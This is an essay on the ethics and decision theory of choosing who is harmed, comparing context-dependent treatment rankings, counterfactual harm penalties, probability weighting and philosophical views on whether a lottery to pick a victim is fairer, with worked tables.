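A menu-dependent ranking compares an option only with the others on offer at the time. If the options come in pairs, the ranking can go round in a circle, as Koch and colleagues accept. They even give a neater example, with three independent lotteries that each pay one of three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 in lottery A, 1, 6 or 8 in lottery B, and 3, 5 or 7 in lottery C. A beats B with a probability of 5/9, B beats C with the same probability, and so does C beat A. They also restate a known theorem about rules that treat both options in a pair alike. Such a rule is sure to avoid intransitivity only if it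 amounts to scoring each option by its own outcome. This strengthens Sawant and Stensrud's case considerably, because it covers every symmetric pairwise rule that makes real use of counterfactuals, including rules that weigh sizes in more complicated ways than adding them up. (The harm penalty escapes because it treats the baseline differently from the alternative.)

A context-dependent ranking compares each option with the full list of options, including any that aren't currently available. Each option gets one score, so the ranking is always transitive. Koch and colleagues consider this the natural approach to the tuberculosis case, and object that Sawant and Stensrud split a single choice among three treatments into three separate pairwise comparisons.

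The objection is fair if the doctor knows about all three treatments from the start. But she may have to decide about strong antibiotics years before anyone develops the weak ones, and adding a treatment to the list can change the order of the others. Koch and colleagues show this with an artificial utility function, but it also happens in the tuberculosis case. Suppose that a patient's outcomes on the three treatments are independent, and score each treatment by the average number of rivals that it beats for a patient. (This calculation isn't in the papers.)

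| Treatments on the list | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the first two** | 0.42 | 0.58 | not on the list |
| **All three** | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

When the only options are strong antibiotics and no treatment, strong antibiotics rank first. Adding weak antibiotics moves the option of no treatment into first place, even though weak antibiotics rank last and patients respond to the other two options as before. It would be hard to explain to a patient why the invention of a worse drug was a reason to stop treating her.

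The harm-penalised rule with a fixed baseline also depends on context, but only through the baseline. A new drug can't change the ranking of the existing treatments unless it becomes the baseline. This is quite likely in medicine, because a successful drug usually becomes the standard care against which doctors judge the next one.

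## Choosing the victim by lottery

The choice of baseline also affects a simpler case, in which exactly one of n people will die. Under one policy the victim is Ann, and under the other a fair lottery picks the victim, so everyone has a one in n risk. Most people would probably call the lottery fairer.

Judge Baldwin said much the same at the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force some of the passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Baldwin said the victims should have been chosen by lot, because a draw puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. A draw isn't needed to guard against partiality if whoever picks Ann is already impartial and picks her, say, because her name comes first in the alphabet. It's less clear whether putting people on an equal footing is a good reason for a draw when the same number die either way.

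### Diamond's coin toss and Harsanyi's reply

The economist Peter Diamond raised the question using a benefit rather than a harm. His 1967 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to a theorem by John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society both obey the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He concluded that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

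Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992) sets out Diamond's example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin for it. If the government cares equally about both people, A having the good is as good as B having it. The independence axiom then implies that a coin toss between these outcomes is no better than either one. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a fair chance, so he rejected the axiom for social choices.

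Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries don't make an allocation fairer. He added that even if chance had some value, accidents of birth and life history already supply it, and he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal agree that natural chance is as good as artificial chance, but they think some form of chance is desirable. Their theory calls for a draw only if the two options are equally good to begin with. They may not be, because the chances people have already had can change how much weight society gives each person.

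The reply is somewhat convincing if Ann is in danger because lightning happened to strike near her. It is less convincing if an official picks her by name, because her parents didn't choose her name at random.

### What each measure says

Here H is the expected number of people harmed, summed over the whole group.

| | Ann dies | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of deaths** | 1 | 1 |
| **H if nobody dies under the baseline** | 1 | 1 |
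| **Individual risks** | 1 for Ann, 0 for the rest | 1/n for everyone |
| **H if Ann dies under the baseline** | 0 | (n − 1)/n |
| **H if the lottery is the baseline** | (n − 1)/n | 0 |

Both policies cause the same number of deaths. They also cause the same counterfactual harm if nobody would die under the baseline, because the one victim would then have lived, whoever it is. Only the individual risks distinguish the policies without favouring whichever is already in place. An interventional measure can do this only by treating Ann as a subgroup of one, which amounts to looking up her individual risk.

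If Ann's death is the baseline, the lottery is harmful because, with probability (n − 1)/n, it picks someone who would otherwise have lived. With 100 people, the harm H is 0.99. The benefit B is also 0.99, since Ann survives whenever someone else is picked. The lottery therefore scores −0.99λ relative to letting Ann die, so a decision maker with any positive harm aversion λ rejects it. If drawing lots were the custom instead, the same decision maker would keep the lottery and refuse to let the captain choose.

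A rule that counts increases in risk more heavily than equal reductions still opposes the lottery, even if it averages over chance before comparing, as Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed for Russian roulette. The safer revolver improved the player's chances and left nobody worse off. The lottery lowers Ann's risk by 0.99, but it raises the risk of each of the other 99 people from zero to 1 in 100, and those increases also add up to 0.99.

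No weighted sum of people's chances with equal weights can favour the lottery, because the chances always add up to the same total. Epstein and Segal therefore drop the independence axiom and put two other requirements in its place:

- **Mixture symmetry:** if two options are equally good, choosing between them with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as choosing with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, and likewise for any other pair of chances.
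- **Randomisation preference:** if two options are equally good but people disagree about which they prefer, tossing a coin between them is better than either.

Together with some standard assumptions, these imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One simple version for two people is

W = k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where k is at least 0 and less than 1. Let each person's expected utility be their chance of survival. If Ann dies for certain, the chances are 0 and 1, and W = k. If a coin decides, both chances are 1/2, and W = (1 + k)/2, which is higher for every permitted k. At k = 1, W would be the square of the total, and the advantage of the coin would vanish.

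### When small risks loom large

The individual risks show that the policies differ, but not which is better. In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021), Heidari, Barocas and colleagues propose a way to predict how people will judge such lists of risks. They point out that many policy debates start only after total harm has fallen to a roughly fixed level, so expected harm can't explain why people prefer one policy to another.

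Their model uses probability weighting, the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If w(p) is the weight that people give to a probability p, the perceived harm of a policy is

w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ)

A standard formula for w, which the economist Drazen Prelec derived in 1998, is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

with α between 0 and 1. It leaves 0, 1 and about 0.37 unchanged, raises probabilities below 0.37 and lowers those above it. Smaller values of α mean more distortion.

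With n = 1,000 and α = 0.65, each person's risk is 1 in 1,000, so −ln p is 6.91. Raising this to the power 0.65 gives 3.51, and exp(−3.51) is about 0.03. Each person's risk therefore counts as 3 percent, thirty times its real size. The perceived harm of the lottery across all 1,000 people is about 30, compared with 1 for Ann's certain death. The table also gives the perceived harm of smaller lotteries, in which everyone outside the draw is safe.

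| People in the draw | Risk of each | α = 0.5 | α = 0.65 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (Ann)** | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **2** | 50% | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| **3** | 33% | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| **10** | 10% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| **100** | 1% | 12 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| **1,000** | 0.1% | 72 | 30 | 9.2 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that, with this formula, splitting the risk equally between two people always gives the lowest total. Under the model, a coin toss between Ann and Bob is therefore better than picking Ann, as Diamond argued, but a fair draw among all 1,000 people is far worse than picking her.

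For benefits, a higher total is better, so the results reverse. With 1,000 claimants, a lottery is better under the model, but in Diamond's example the coin toss has a perceived benefit of 0.91 at α = 0.65, compared with 1 for giving the good to A. This contradicts the judgement that started the debate, which was that the coin toss is better.

Heidari and colleagues aim to explain the policies that governments choose, not to recommend any. They support their model with policies that resemble its predictions, not with experiments in which people choose between lists of risks. Their main example is the US military draft. Men used to be eligible from 18 to 26, and the Selective Service System complained that a young man spent those years not knowing whether the army would call him up. A later system called men first in the year they turned 20, in an order set by a birthday lottery, and lowered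 their priority each year after that. This made the risk more concentrated without requiring a change in the size of the army.

A simpler explanation is that waiting makes it hard to plan. Epstein and Segal mention that people have to plan their lives before a draft lottery takes place, unless it is held at birth. A system that mostly settles within a year whether a man will be drafted reduces this difficulty, even for men who judge probabilities perfectly.

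The model also predicts that risk will be more concentrated than in an ordinary draft lottery. If 1,000 people must suffer a harm and α is 0.65, the perceived total is lowest when about 1,340 people share the risk, at about 75 percent each. (The published formula for the ratio of people at risk to people harmed gives its natural logarithm by mistake.) A draft lottery among all 20-year-olds would match this only if the army needed three quarters of them.

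It's also unclear whose feelings the sum measures. Heidari and colleagues suggest that w(p) could be a person's own worry about their risk, or society's discomfort at the thought of that person as a victim. Worry is a real harm, but the organisers could remove most of it by holding the draw before telling people about it. If the sum measures society's discomfort, the model's ranking is odd. Psychologists find that a single identifiable victim troubles people most, but the model rates Ann's certain death as only slightly worse than a coin toss, and much better than a draw in which nobody can name the victim beforehand.

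### People who ignore small risks

Beckers and colleagues adopt probability weighting but think people sometimes ignore small risks. They cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who observed that people either neglect or overweight very unlikely events. In an invented example, driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal crash, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves it. People still want a driverless car that goes at the limit, which makes sense if they treat both risks as zero. After the attacks of September 11, many Americans overweighted the risk of flying and drove instead, which led to more deaths.

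Beckers and colleagues use this to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. People seem to think that one premature death is worse than 5 million headaches, and that exposing 5 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death from a poisonous gas is worse still. Yet they see nothing wrong with 5 million people driving out to buy headache pills, even when each trip carries the same risk. These judgments seem to form a cycle, but Beckers and colleagues say that people overweight the unfamiliar risk from gas and ignore the familiar risk from driving.

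In the lottery among 1,000 people, the perceived harm could therefore be 30 or zero, although one person is certain to die. If it's zero, the lottery beats picking Ann, but only because everyone disregards a risk that will kill one of them. A theory that allows both answers can fit almost any preference unless something else fixes the weights. One guide from Beckers and colleagues is that people tend to underweight rare events they know from experience and overweight those they have only read about. People would presumably know a lottery to choose who dies only from a description, so they would tend to overweight its risk.

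Another problem with their formula, which Heidari and colleagues avoid, is that it weights the probability of each possible state of the world, not each person's total risk. Suppose somebody draws one of 1,000 tickets under both policies, but the policy that picks Ann does so whatever the result. Compared with an alternative where nobody dies, Ann is harmed in 1,000 states, each with a weight of 0.03, so her certain death counts as 30, the same as the lottery.

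Their extra penalty for harming one group disproportionately works better here. If each person counts as a protected group of one, picking Ann gives her an expected harm of 1, against an average of 1 in 1,000, and triggers the penalty. Under the lottery, everyone's expected harm equals the average, so there is no penalty. This agrees with Diamond if expected harm is calculated before the draw. After the draw, the loser's harm is as far above the average as Ann's, so the lottery is penalized too.

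### Claims and chances

The philosopher John Broome explains the value of a lottery in terms of people's claims. *Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann 2022) summarises his view as requiring that claims be satisfied "in proportion to their strength". A hundred people with equal claims to survive can't share 99 survivals equally, but a lottery can give each of them a 99 percent chance of surviving. Choosing Ann as the victim without a lottery satisfies the other 99 claims completely and hers not at all.

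Other philosophers, including George Sher and David Wasserman, think that a lottery is fair only as a tie-breaker between exactly equal claims. Broome would also hold lotteries between unequal claims. If one patient's claim to a drug were twice as strong as another's, the first patient would get a two in three chance of receiving it. The drawback is that the patient with the weaker claim sometimes wins. On either view, a lottery is justified only if fairness matters more than whatever else is at stake. Diamond's example is a tie, so someone can agree with him and still reject a lottery that would lead to an extra death.

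Spiekermann argues that the loser is owed both an equal chance and a true statement that they could easily have won. He imagines two people who need the same indivisible good. Exactly one of them was conceived on an even date, and nobody knows which. As far as anyone can tell, giving the good to that person offers both people the same odds as a coin toss. But someone conceived on a different date would almost certainly have had different genes, so the loser couldn't have won without being somebody else. With a coin toss, a slight change in the throw would have reversed the result.

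If Spiekermann is right, even a list of individual risks can leave out something that matters to the victim, at least when the risks only reflect what people know. His view also suggests an answer to Harsanyi. Ann got her genes in the biological lottery, but no earlier Ann existed who could have drawn better ones. This answer works better for accidents of birth than for accidents of later life, although Spiekermann thinks that a person who had led a very different life would also be a poor substitute for the actual loser.

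### What could have happened

Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* bases the value of a lottery on people's chances of survival. Suppose that Ahmed has a 50 percent chance of surviving the year and Bogart has a 67 percent chance, and we can raise one of these chances by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same whichever we choose. Stefánsson thinks we should help Ahmed, because we can justify that choice to Bogart by telling him that he is already safer, but we would have no similar justification to give Ahmed if we helped Bogart.

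The principle favours the lottery over picking Ann. If there are four people and Ann is picked, her chance of survival is 0 and each of the others has a 100 percent chance. Transferring 25 percentage points to Ann from each of the others in turn gives everyone a 75 percent chance, as in the fair lottery. Each transfer goes from someone with a higher chance to Ann, and never leaves her with a higher chance than that person.

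However, Stefánsson mentions that there may be reason for an exception when we can ensure that the better-off person survives. With that exception, the argument no longer works for Ann, because each of the other three is certain to survive until they give up some of their chance. The exception would also stop the principle from supporting a coin toss for a kidney between two dying patients, one of Stefánsson's main examples.

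In another of his examples, a miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead fund safety measures that raise each of 100 other miners' chances of survival from 98 to 98.98 percent. If rescued, the trapped miner would also have a 98 percent chance, so both options reduce expected deaths by 0.98. With a further assumption about adding up small benefits, Stefánsson's principle favours the rescue, and he says that many people and policy makers would agree. Probability weighting favours the safety measures. At α = 0.65, the perceived harm is about 8.9 with the rescue and 7.8 with the safety measures, because cutting 100 small risks seems to achieve so much. Both theories start from individual risks, but Stefánsson's principle gives priority to people in great danger, while probability weighting gives priority to people who overestimate a small danger.

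Sceptics hold that only the result matters. Stefánsson names Nir Eyal, Wasserman and Shlomi Segall among those who deny that tossing a coin for the kidney is better than giving it to one patient. Sceptics can appeal to State Dominance, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good however the world turns out. Whichever ticket comes up, one person dies, which is exactly as bad as Ann's death, so the principle implies that the lottery and the policy of picking Ann are equally good. Many theories on which inequality is bad have the same implication, because they are based on how well off people end up, not on the chances they had.

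Broome avoids this conclusion by including how the victim was chosen in the description of the result. "Ann dies after an unfair choice" is then a different result from "Ann dies after a fair draw", and may be worse, perhaps because unfair treatment is itself bad for her. Koch and colleagues similarly include a patient's other potential outcomes in the description of a result.

If unfair treatment harms Ann as much as a fraction u of a death, counterfactual harm can differ between picking her and holding the lottery. If nobody dies under the baseline, H is 1 + u for picking Ann and 1 for the lottery. But if Ann's death is the baseline, the harm-penalised rule accepts the lottery only when u exceeds λ(n − 1)/n. With 100 people and λ = 1, being picked unfairly would have to be more than 99% as bad as dying.

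Stefánsson prefers to describe results only by who lives and who dies. He thinks fairness lies in the relation between what happened and what could have happened, and he gives up State Dominance. He regards this as a choice between models, with no conclusive argument on either side. But he worries that adding details to results too freely would make principles like State Dominance empty. Broome guards against this by distinguishing two results only if it's rational to prefer one to the other, though sceptics and supporters of lotteries disagree about whether such a preference is rational.

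Stefánsson also has an argument against State Dominance that doesn't involve fairness. In the example, one person enjoys risk and another dislikes it. One of them will get a well-being of 50 for certain, and the other will get an even chance of 30 or 70. Both want the gamble to go to the person who enjoys risk. But swapping the prospects only changes who gets which level of well-being, so an impartial planner who accepts State Dominance must be indifferent to who gets the gamble. Stefánsson thinks this disrespects people's preferences.

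The argument is persuasive for that case, where everyone prefers the same choice. It supports the lottery less well, because 99 of the 100 people are better off if Ann is certain to die. Stefánsson replies that once we accept one exception to State Dominance, it's hard to see why we shouldn't accept another. But a sceptic can limit the exception to choices that everyone prefers.

### Drawing again

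Suppose Ann and Bob toss a coin to decide who dies, and Bob loses. The choice is now between Bob's certain death and another toss, which looks just like the original choice. Someone who preferred a toss the first time should apparently want another, and so on without end, so nobody would ever be chosen.

Epstein and Segal reply that this treats the first toss as if it had never happened. Bob had an equal chance in that toss, and once he has lost, he no longer has an equal claim to survive. If the plan is to toss again whenever Bob loses, his risk of death is 1/4 and Ann's is 3/4. Under their welfare function with k = 0, that plan scores 0.375, while a single toss scores 0.5. Tossing twice and ignoring the first result would keep the risks equal, but it would be no better than tossing once.

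To formalize this, they judge what to do after a toss by asking which complete plan was best before it. The welfare function then has to change as chances are used up, giving the loser less weight than before. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money. Under the original welfare function, it would be best after the toss to give both units of money to the loser, who would then have a total value of 3 instead of 2.

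Giving the loser all the money would have been a worse plan for both people, though it may look kinder. Before the toss, their expected utility is 6.5 under that plan and 7 if they split the money. Harsanyi's objection depends on the assumption that past chances don't affect what should be done next, and anyone who accepts that assumption will find it hard to refuse Bob a second toss.
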